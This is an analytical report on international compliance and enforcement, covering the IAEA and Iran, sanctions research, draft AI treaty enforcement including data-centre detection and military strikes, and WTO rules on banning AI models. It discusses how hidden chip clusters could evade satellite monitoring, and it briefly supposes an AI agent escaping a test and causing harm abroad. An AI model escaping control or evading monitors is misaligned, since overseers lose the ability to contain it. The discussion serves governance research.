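The IAEA Statute contains no test for non-compliance, so similar facts can lead to different results. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%. The IAEA's Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea non-compliant. The small quantity and South Korea's cooperation with the investigation were sensible reasons for leniency, but South Korea was also an American ally, and without a test nobody can show which reason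 mattered more.

### From the Board to the Security Council

The Statute obliges the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council but sets no deadline. In June 2025 the Board postponed the report and expressed support for talks between Iran and the United States. A year later, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board found that Iran had corrected nothing but postponed the report again. On 9 September 2026, nearly 15 months after finding Iran non-compliant, the Board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report it, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In an earlier case against Iran, the same step took about four months, from September 2005 to February 2006.

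The Security Council can order every UN member to apply sanctions, but only if at least nine of its 15 members vote in favour and none of the five permanent members vetoes the decision. After the 2006 report, the Council ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment. When Iran refused, it adopted four rounds of sanctions between 2006 and 2010, with Russia and China voting in favour. By 2026 both countries opposed even the referral. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

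*UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (News, 2026) reports that the UN Security Council voted 11 to two on 27 October to hear from Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general. Russia and China could not keep the subject off the agenda because the veto does not apply to procedural votes, but they could still veto any new sanctions.

### The snapback

The old UN sanctions had already returned through a process that did not depend on the Board's finding. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme and the Security Council ended its sanctions. The negotiators thought Russia or China might one day protect Iran, so they made sure a veto could not stop the sanctions from returning. Any country in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them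 lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025, citing Iran's breaches of the deal's limits, including the limit on its stock of enriched uranium. On 19 September only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

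Russia and China deny that the sanctions are in force. They argue that the three European countries had no right to use the procedure because they had broken the deal themselves and skipped its process for resolving disputes. They add that the Council's 2015 resolution expired on 18 October 2025, and that the sanctions question ended with it. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office says in *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate* that the sanctions are "fully in force" and bind every UN member.

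The European position seems to fit the resolution's text better, because the three countries were still in the deal and the clause requires only that a participant give notice. The United States had a much weaker case when it tried the same thing in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and almost every Council member rejected the attempt. But no court has ruled on the 2025 snapback, and Russia and China can ignore the sanctions without a ruling.

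Under the snapback clause, Russia and China cannot veto the return of UN sanctions on Iran, but they can still veto renewing the mandate of the experts who monitor those sanctions. They did so on 17 September 2026, although 11 Security Council members supported the renewal, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the United States now wants to set up a separate multilateral panel. Such a panel could publish evidence of violations, but Russia and China would have little reason to accept it.

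### What happened to the inspections

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's finding, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November after the Board passed another resolution against it, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025).

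A year later Iran had still not given the agency information about its declared material or access to it, with the main exception of the Bushehr power plant, Grossi said in JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). The unverified material includes about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade.

Iran argues that the attacks made safe inspections "materially impossible", according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*. That is a serious defence for the bombed sites, but Grossi told the Security Council that Iran had also withheld access to sites that had not been attacked. The agency has known much less about Iran's uranium since it declared Iran in breach. The bombing probably did more than the Board's votes to end inspections, but the cancelled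 agreement shows that a country that controls the evidence can respond to formal pressure by withholding access.

### Chemical weapons, ozone and money laundering

Other international bodies use different triggers and penalties. The table includes the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of about 40 members that sets standards against money laundering but is not a treaty body.

| Regime | Trigger | Who decides | Measure | Known effect |
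|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A state fails to correct a violation in the time allowed | All member states, by a two-thirds vote | Loss of votes and offices; referral to the UN in grave cases | Syria did not comply |
| Montreal Protocol, for outsiders | A state has not joined | The treaty itself | Members may not trade ozone-destroying chemicals with it | Every UN member joined |
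| Montreal Protocol, for members | A state misses a deadline | The meeting of member states | Help and an action plan first, then a warning or loss of treaty rights | Most late countries caught up |
| FATF | A poor review of a country's laws and their enforcement | FATF members, by consensus | Public listing; for the worst cases, a call for financial restrictions | Less foreign money, faster changes in the law |

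Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus. In April 2020 investigators from the convention's organisation reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in 2017. Unlike the Board in Vienna, they stated how sure they were. Syria was given 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities, but did not do so. In April 2021 the member states voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office.

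Syria lost only its privileges under the convention and was still bound by all its duties. President Bashar al-Assad's government evidently did not value those privileges much. Stronger measures would have needed Security Council approval, and Russia and China had vetoed sanctions there over Syria's chemical weapons in 2017. Real cooperation began only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024.

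The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It bans members from trading these chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, considers this threat a main reason every country joined. But cheap substitutes also became available quickly, and China and India joined only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs. Because the threat and the money came at about the same time, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

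A country that falls behind on its obligations under the Montreal Protocol can report itself. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending production of ozone-depleting chemicals. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals and made further help conditional on better data. Donors then paid to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000. This approach suits a government that is willing to comply but short of money, though it would do little about one that is hiding a programme.

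The FATF leaves most of the punishment to banks. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list", and banks in other countries respond by making extra checks or avoiding customers there. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists writing for the International Monetary Fund in 2021, estimated that a listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an amount equal to 7.6% of its annual output on average. A 2016 study for the Center for Global Development used bank payment messages to count payments instead, and found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer.

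The political scientist Julia Morse found that countries listed by the FATF passed laws against terrorist financing sooner than others. Passing a law is easier than enforcing it, however. Critics also say the lists hurt poor countries most. Listing puts less pressure on countries with little foreign business to lose. The FATF has called for full financial restrictions on Iran since February 2020, but US sanctions had already cut most of Iran's ties with foreign banks.

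### How often sanctions on states succeed

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues, is the best-known count of how often economic sanctions work. It examines 204 episodes since the First World War and finds at least partial success in 34%. Sanctions worked about half the time when the aim was a modest change of policy, but only about 30% of the time when the aim was a change of government or another major concession.

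These figures depend on the scoring. Each episode gets one to four points for how far the target gave in and one to four for how much the sanctions contributed. The score is the product of the two, and nine or more counts as a success. If the target gave in partly (three) and the sanctions helped substantially (three), the episode scores nine and is a success. If the target gave in completely (four) but the sanctions contributed little (two), it scores eight and is a failure. Changing one judgment by one point can therefore change the result.

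In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape rechecked an earlier edition of the data, which counted sanctions as successful in 40 of 115 cases. He accepted only five of those successes, or about 4% of all cases. Of the other 35, he argued, 18 were decided by force, eight involved no real concession by the target, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were too unclear to judge. Kimberly Elliott, who co-wrote the original study, replied that Pape gave sanctions credit only when they worked alone, although governments usually combine them with other pressure. Pape's test is the right one for judging whether sanctions can replace force, while Elliott's is better for deciding whether to add them to diplomacy.

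Both counts may miss the most effective sanctions, which work as threats and are never imposed. Daniel Drezner has argued that targets likely to give in do so when first threatened, so the sanctions that go ahead tend to be against the most stubborn. Nicholas Miller found this pattern in nuclear policy. After the United States made sanctions against proliferators credible in the late 1970s, countries that depended on American trade and support mostly stopped starting weapons programmes, and the few that still did had less to lose. Looking only at Iran and North Korea would therefore make the threat of sanctions seem weaker than it is.

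How often sanctions succeed also depends on their purpose. Thomas Biersteker and colleagues assessed UN sanctions since the early 1990s against three aims. The sanctions changed the target's behaviour in only about 10% of episodes, but they restricted what it could do in a little over a quarter, and effectively signalled that it had broken a norm in a similar share. For example, a ban on selling centrifuge parts can slow a nuclear programme even if the government never changes its mind.

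The sanctions on Iran could count as a success or a failure, depending on the year and the goal. The Security Council demanded in 2006 that Iran stop enriching uranium, and Iran did not agree to that in the 2015 deal. But it gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium under the deal, and sanctions were among the reasons it negotiated. A researcher scoring the case in 2016 could reasonably have called it a partial success. In 2018, the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions while Iran was still keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later.

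## Enforcement clauses proposed for AI agreements

No AI agreement in force lets states punish each other for breaking technical rules, but researchers have drafted clauses that would. A draft treaty from 2025 would permit military strikes on data centres as a last resort. A plan from 2023 would instead close markets to countries with weak AI rules.

### The 2025 draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty of 15 articles by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

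Any country could join the treaty's coalition, but an Executive Council would run it. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the Council, and both would have to agree to every decision. A technical body would keep the records, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits, and either country could veto its actions.

The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

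Two clauses in the draft would make it easier to prove a case against a state. The first requires each government to prevent violations by anyone in its jurisdiction, so a company's illegal training run would put its government in breach even if the government had no control over the company. The second presumes that unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so the accuser would not have to prove intent.

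The response to a suspected violation would normally escalate in this order:

1. A state raises its concern with the suspected state, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Council can order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must give access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from other members may search people and vehicles leaving the site.
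3. If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".
4. States try trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. States take Protective Actions, which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

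A state could take the last step without the Council's permission if it had "credible evidence" that someone was pursuing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, and if its action was necessary and proportionate. In an emergency it could skip the earlier steps. It would have to publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and the Council would review the action afterwards. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

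These powers would also apply to countries that never joined or had left. A departing member would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

Scher and colleagues base the use of force on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article concerns armed attacks, and training a model is not one in the ordinary sense. Members of the treaty might be held to what they had signed, but a country outside it would not have agreed to its terms, and the Charter's ban on force takes priority over other treaties. A strike on a non-member would be very hard to justify without Security Council approval.

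### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose governments had adopted and enforced minimum standards. These standards might require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train them and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would inspect the companies, although a small country could ask the organisation to do the technical work.

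Members would refuse products whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could stop selling that country chips and other inputs. To be certified, a country might have to write these restrictions into its own law. Governments often leave the burden of punishing a violator to others. This rule would make the penalty automatic, so governments would have to make a political effort to avoid imposing it.

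The proposal borrows from the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and efforts to prevent money laundering. Trager and colleagues note that the share of countries complying with the anti-money-laundering standards rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They also acknowledge that if one large market left, others might follow.

Certification would work better against a negligent government than a secretive one. It relies on national regulators for most of its information, and it excludes AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether a product had been designed with a banned model.

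Nobody had created such an organisation by December 2026. The closest official proposal came in November, when President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept a set of safety principles, the Paris Call, to get access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He made the argument in a video message to a summit, which is far from a trade rule. His condition would also test whether companies had accepted the principles, while Trager and colleagues want to test whether a government enforces them.

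### Evidence against a state

Under the 2025 draft, each member would have 120 days to register its large chip clusters, with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors could compare the register with manufacturers' sales records. If a chip had been sold but was neither registered nor certified as destroyed, the government would have to explain where it was, much as Iran had to account for missing uranium.

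A missing chip does not prove secret training, however. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, so the Chinese government might not know where some of them are.

An inspection is the best evidence that a data centre exists, because server racks and cooling equipment are unmistakable from inside. To find out what the chips have been calculating, inspectors would need cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and the operator's records. They could also rerun part of a declared job, and if the results differed, the declaration was probably false.

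Specialists largely agree on verification methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including verification reports by Baker and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart. All three reports include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, monitoring devices on and around the chips, and challenge inspections.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that monitoring built into the chips needs two to five years of development before it could withstand covert cheating by a state. Until then, they would rely on inspectors and require operators to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. To prove a violation of this rule, an inspector would only have to show that such chips were running.

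Registers and inspections cannot reveal a site that nobody has declared or suspected, so states would depend on satellites, spies and insiders to find one. The draft encourages governments to share intelligence but does not oblige them to. Trager and colleagues suggest following the IAEA, which began to use national intelligence after the discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iraq but kept its ability to check that intelligence itself.

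The draft would protect insiders by canceling confidentiality agreements that would silence them, offering them and their families asylum, and making retaliation a violation in itself. An insider's documents could prove that a government had ordered a secret project, which a satellite photograph cannot do.

### How small a secret data centre can be

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail. Public research has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

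Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the test facilities were not hidden, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

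The table shows how quickly a secret cluster could reach two proposed limits. It assumes that large clusters are as efficient as small ones and, following Scher and colleagues, that the chips run at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers.

| H100s | How visible the site is | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | The draft treaty would not monitor it | 2 years | 2,000 years |
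| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Has cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Satellites usually find it unless someone hides it | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide | 3 hours | 4 months |

A state could therefore break the draft's limit of 10²⁴ in 12 days at a site that satellites would probably miss. Two of the other proposals, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, set the limit at 10²⁷, which would be much easier to enforce but allow far more powerful models. Scher and colleagues prefer the lower limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

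Better algorithms make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall 81-fold in four years, and 16 unmonitored chips could do in nine days what once took them two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold on its own.

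Scher and colleagues propose banning research that makes training more efficient. They would also let the head of the technical body lower the limits immediately, for up to 30 days without the Council's approval. The research ban would be harder to verify than the chip rules. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and inspectors could interview these people and track their employment. But they admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

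The draft also assumes that existing models cannot do much to advance AI research. That was reasonable in August 2025. Since then, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, AI systems have made a decade's worth of progress in mathematics within months. A treaty negotiated now would probably also have to monitor how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting new training.

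### When the violator is a great power

The Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites and a finding against itself. The formal procedure would therefore be effective against every country except these two, which develop most frontier models.

Scher and colleagues respond that both countries would run their own verification, with full access to the technical body's data, and could act alone if they found cheating. They argue that no agreement can stop a state from protecting itself. This is realistic, but it would make the threat of an attack the main sanction between two nuclear powers, and neither would plausibly bomb the other over a training run 20% above the limit. Barring the accused member from voting would let the Council impose milder penalties, though it might also keep both countries from signing.

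Arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union had the same weakness. The United States accused Russia of violating their treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and eventually responded by withdrawing from it in 2019.

Trager and colleagues would avoid the Security Council because they consider referrals to it "highly politicized". Under their plan, each member would close its own market, so no single country could veto the penalty. But cutting off American AI products would be expensive for countries that depend on them, including EU members.

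### False accusations

Suppose a screening method detects every secret data centre and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, for which the method would produce three to 13 false alarms. It would produce 100 to 300 for the 10,000 to 30,000 sites above 0.1 megawatts. A country with a third of those sites would have at least 33 false alarms, more than the 20 challenge inspections that the draft allows in one country each year.

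The draft's deadlines for explanations, inspections and public statements reduce the risk that a false alarm leads to an attack. But a state that claims an emergency can skip the explanation and the inspection, and the Council's review comes after the damage. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could also veto a finding that the attack was unjustified. Scher and colleagues reply that states already take such action without written rules, and that explicit limits make misuse less likely.

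Written limits would probably help, but "credible evidence" is a low standard for an irreversible act. The draft's rule on switching off chips suits weak evidence much better, because the operator can turn them back on if the suspicion proves wrong.

### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are still discussing whether to have common rules, and none of the main texts of autumn 2026 provides for penalties. On 21 September, 22 leaders asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The next day, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as reported in Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*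 (2026).

Trump's alternative is an accord he signed that month with the leaders of six US companies. It states that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt controls and audits. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former US official criticises this wording as impossible to enforce.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Its signatories promised independent evaluations, early warnings of serious incidents and ways to shut models down. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that governments also committed to clarifying who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders. Clarifying liability could eventually help victims get compensation, but it is not a penalty for breaking the commitments. Libnanews' *International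 security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's statement mentioned no system of sanctions.

Six countries and ten companies backed the Paris Call at first, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, agreed with the text but told Global News that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

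On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to start discussing a framework for managing AI risks. He wants it in place by next year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. As reported in WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), his proposals included comparable safety assessments, shared lessons from incidents and help for countries to test models, but no penalties. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to negotiate.

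## What trade rules allow

A country can ban AI models it considers unsafe without an AI treaty, but the ban could break trade promises that nearly every government has made. The most important of these are in the agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members include the United States, China and the EU. Only members can bring cases at the WTO, so if the European Commission ordered an American model off the market, the US government would have to complain on the developer's behalf. A panel of trade experts would decide whether the order broke the rules. If it did and the EU changed nothing, the WTO could eventually let the United States retaliate.

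### Promises about goods and services

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods. Under Article I, a member must treat every other member's goods as well as it treats any country's goods ("most-favoured-nation" treatment). Under Article III, it must treat imported goods no worse than its own. Article XI bans most prohibitions and quotas on imports and exports, though it allows duties. A discretionary export licence can break Article XI, so the article applies to export controls on chips as well as to import bans.

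The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) covers mandatory rules about a product's characteristics or the way companies make it. Such rules may not discriminate or restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim such as safety. Governments should start from international standards where suitable ones exist, and they must show other members their drafts in time for comments.

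The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) is looser. A member must treat all foreign suppliers equally in nearly every sector, but it has to open its market and treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own only in the sectors listed in its "schedule" of commitments.

### Whether a model is a good or a service

Whether software counts as a good or a service can decide a case, because Article XI of the GATT protects every good automatically, while the GATS protects market access for services only where a country has promised it. WTO members have argued since the 1990s about how to classify software that customers download, without settling the question.

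| How the model reaches the customer | Likely classification | Rules an import ban would meet |
|---|---|---|
| Built into a robot or phone | Good | GATT, and the TBT Agreement for technical requirements |
| Weights on a physical drive | Good | The same |
| Weights downloaded from a website | Disputed | GATT or GATS, depending on the answer |
| Answers sent from the developer's server | Service | GATS, with market access only in sectors the country has opened |

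Most customers use frontier models through a server, so the services agreement matters most. The United States and the EU have both promised to open "computer and related services", a category from a 1991 UN list that includes data processing. A government would have a weak defence if it argued that nobody had chatbots in mind when it made this promise, because of two rulings by the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court. In *US – Gambling* (2005), the court rejected the United States' argument that a promise about "other recreational services" did not cover online betting. In *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009), it ruled that a promise about distributing sound recordings covered music sent over the internet.

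A government would do better to argue that a model giving medical advice supplies a medical service, and that the government never agreed to open that sector to foreign suppliers. This argument works for a specialised product but is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which may write software and give medical advice in the same conversation.

In *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*, 고 (2026), a South Korean trade official, also points out that the TBT Agreement is based on the assumption that products are physical goods that stay the same, while AI is partly a service and keeps changing. A toaster stays the same after it passes inspection, but a developer can update a model overnight, so an importing country has a reason to ask for repeated checks that would look excessive for a toaster.

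### Barring models from uncertified states

Suppose country A bars AI models from any country that lacks a certified safety regime, as in the 2023 certification proposal, but does so without a treaty. It certifies country B and refuses to certify country C. A developer in country C sells access to a chatbot hosted on its own servers and exports robots that run the same model.

The robots are goods, so the ban violates Article XI unless an exception applies. If A committed in its schedule to open computer services without a reservation, banning the chatbot violates that commitment too, because the Appellate Body treated a total ban on remote supply in *US – Gambling* as a quota of zero. If A made no such commitment, C can complain only about unequal treatment of the chatbot.

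The complaint about unequal treatment is strong. Equal treatment applies to "like" products and services, broadly those that compete with each other. In *EC – Asbestos* (2001), the Appellate Body held that a health risk can make two otherwise similar products unlike, so A could argue that a dangerous model is not like a safe one. But A's rule isn't based on the model itself. If models from B and C got identical test results, they would differ only in their home governments. A GATT panel considered a distinction of this sort in *Belgian Family Allowances* (1952). Belgium had exempted imports from a charge if the exporting country had a family benefits system like its own, and the panel found that this conflicted with most-favoured-nation treatment.

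C might also argue that A's rule, as applied to the robots, violates the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, although A could answer that the rule sets a condition for C's government, not for a product. Either way, A has probably broken at least one trade commitment and needs an exception.

### Safety as a justification

Article XX of the GATT allows measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". The GATS has a similar exception, plus one for public order, which applies only when there is a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society.

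Countries choose their own level of protection. The *Asbestos* ruling also let a government rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists, which helps A because experts disagree about how dangerous frontier models are. A must still show that the ban contributes to safety and that no less restrictive measure would protect people equally well. C would suggest testing each model instead. A could reply, with good reason, that such tests can miss both dangerous abilities and weak security, but C might then offer inspections by an outside auditor.

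Even a necessary measure fails if the government applies it with "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination". The closest precedent is *US – Shrimp* (1998), which concerned a United States ban on shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. The Appellate Body accepted the aim but ruled against how the United States had applied the ban. Officials had required every country to adopt essentially the American programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. They had also turned away shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods because the country it came from was not certified. The United States then agreed to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised rule in 2001.

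For A, this means accepting a different safety regime that works as well as its own and offering C the same talks it offered B. A should also admit a developer from an uncertified state if the company can prove its own model and security are sound. This exception would weaken the pressure on C's government that certifying states was meant to create, but without it the ban would resemble the version of the shrimp rule that lost. Exempting allies is also risky. Brazil defended a ban on imported retreaded tyres as a health measure and lost in 2007, partly because it had exempted its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc.

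### The security exception

If the safety exception fails, A could invoke Article XXI of the GATT, which lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in three situations. The first two concern nuclear materials and trade in arms or military supplies, and the third is "war or other emergency in international relations". The GATS contains the same exception with small changes.

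Governments avoided a ruling on this clause for decades. *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a case note on the 2019 panel decision, calls the decision the first WTO report to discuss the clause. Russia had stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory on their way to Central Asia, and Ukraine complained. Russia argued that the panel had no authority to judge its security interests.

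The panel disagreed, but Russia still won. *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) divides the exception into parts that the government judges for itself and parts that a panel can check:

- A panel decides whether an emergency exists. It can be an armed conflict, a latent one, a serious crisis or general instability around a state. Ordinary political or economic quarrels are not enough.
- A panel also decides whether the government acted during the emergency.
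- The government chooses its own essential security interests but must explain them in good faith. The further the situation is from war, the more it has to explain.
- The government decides what is necessary, provided its measure meets "a minimum requirement of plausibility" as protection for those interests, in the words quoted in *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019).

A year later, another panel rejected part of a security defense as implausible. Saudi Arabia had cut ties with Qatar and was refusing to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that copied a Qatari sports channel. The panel accepted that there was an emergency, and that stopping Saudi lawyers from working for the Qatari company might serve security. But it saw no plausible connection between security and the refusal to prosecute.

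The steel cases, decided in December 2022, concerned whether an emergency existed. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had each challenged the tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium that the United States imposed in 2018. The United States cited excess steel production around the world. The panels held that an emergency in international relations must be at least comparable to war in gravity, and that a glut of steel was not. They therefore did not decide whether the tariffs were plausible as security measures.

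A's general ban would probably fail the same test, because a worry that foreign models are unsafe isn't a crisis between states. A would have a better case if C's government had just used an AI model to attack A's power grid and A had responded by banning only models capable of such attacks. Governments are most likely to face a case between these two, in which a private developer's agent escapes and does serious damage abroad. That might be an emergency in the everyday sense but not in international relations.

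### Why the United States rejects review

The United States holds that the words "which it considers" govern the whole clause, so a panel can only note that a member has invoked it. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills observed after the 2019 ruling that the United States and Saudi Arabia were both relying on this reading in their pending cases. After the steel rulings, the US government said the WTO had no authority to second-guess how a member responds to threats to its security.

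The American reading has some support in the text, since the clause leaves the judgment to the member. But if it were right, the three listed situations would serve no purpose, because a government could cite security to justify any trade restriction. The American side also has a practical argument, which is that a government will not give up a measure it thinks vital just because a trade panel found the crisis insufficiently grave. Later events suggest that this prediction is correct, whatever the argument's legal merits.

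### Rulings without an appeal court

The United States appealed the steel rulings in January 2023, knowing that nobody could hear the appeals. The WTO's Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case, and the United States had blocked new appointments since 2017. Membership fell below three in December 2019, and the last member left in November 2020. Under WTO rules, a panel report isn't binding until members adopt it, and they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending, so the steel tariffs stayed in place.

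A government that loses a case over an AI ban can block the ruling by appealing. But the EU, China, Japan, the United Kingdom and others have agreed to let arbitrators decide appeals between them. A Chinese complaint against an EU order could therefore still end in a binding decision, while an American one probably could not, because the United States has not joined the agreement.

A panel report still has some use to the winner. Since 2021, EU law has let the Commission retaliate when an opponent blocks a ruling in this way and refuses arbitration. The WTO has not approved such retaliation, so the opponent may call it illegal and retaliate in turn. A small country that wins against the United States has little to threaten it with. Antigua won the gambling case while the Appellate Body still worked and got permission to retaliate, but the dispute continued for years.

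### Clauses that protect source code

Some trade agreements also forbid governments to demand a foreign company's source code as a condition of letting it sell its software. This could make it harder to gather evidence. Software companies wanted this rule mainly to protect against forced technology transfer in countries such as China.

The agreements differ most in what they let regulators do.

| Agreement | What it protects | Exception for regulators |
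|---|---|---|
| Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) | Source code of mass-market software | Excludes software for critical infrastructure |
| United States–Mexico–Canada (USMCA) | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | A specific investigation, inspection or court case, with safeguards for secrecy |
| EU–Japan | Source code | Competition cases, plus the general exceptions |
| EU–United Kingdom | Source code | Competition cases and rules on the safety of users online, plus the general exceptions |

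The European Commission's power to inspect models extends to source code. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot use a source-code clause to challenge that power, because the EU and the United States have no trade agreement that contains one. A British or Japanese developer could try, because the EU's agreements with those countries do. Against a British developer, the Commission would cite the exception for online safety. That exception fits a case about a chatbot that gives its users dangerous advice better than a case about an agent that escapes from a test and attacks someone who was never a user. In the agent's case, the Commission would need the general exceptions for public security or for life and health. Under the Japanese agreement, it would need those general exceptions in any case that did not concern competition.

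The USMCA version suits AI enforcement better because it expressly allows a regulator to examine code for a specific inquiry. A law that made every Canadian developer hand over its code before release would be harder to defend as "specific". The clauses probably don't protect a model's weights, which are an AI developer's most valuable secret, because it is a stretch to call weights an algorithm expressed in source code.

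In October 2023 the United States itself withdrew its support for a clause on source code in the WTO's talks on electronic commerce, partly to keep room to regulate its own technology companies. The text that many members settled on in 2024 does not cover source code.

### The AI Act and the chip controls at the WTO

No government appears to have brought a formal WTO case against the AI Act. The academic paper *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* says that trade lawyers have paid little close attention to the Act.

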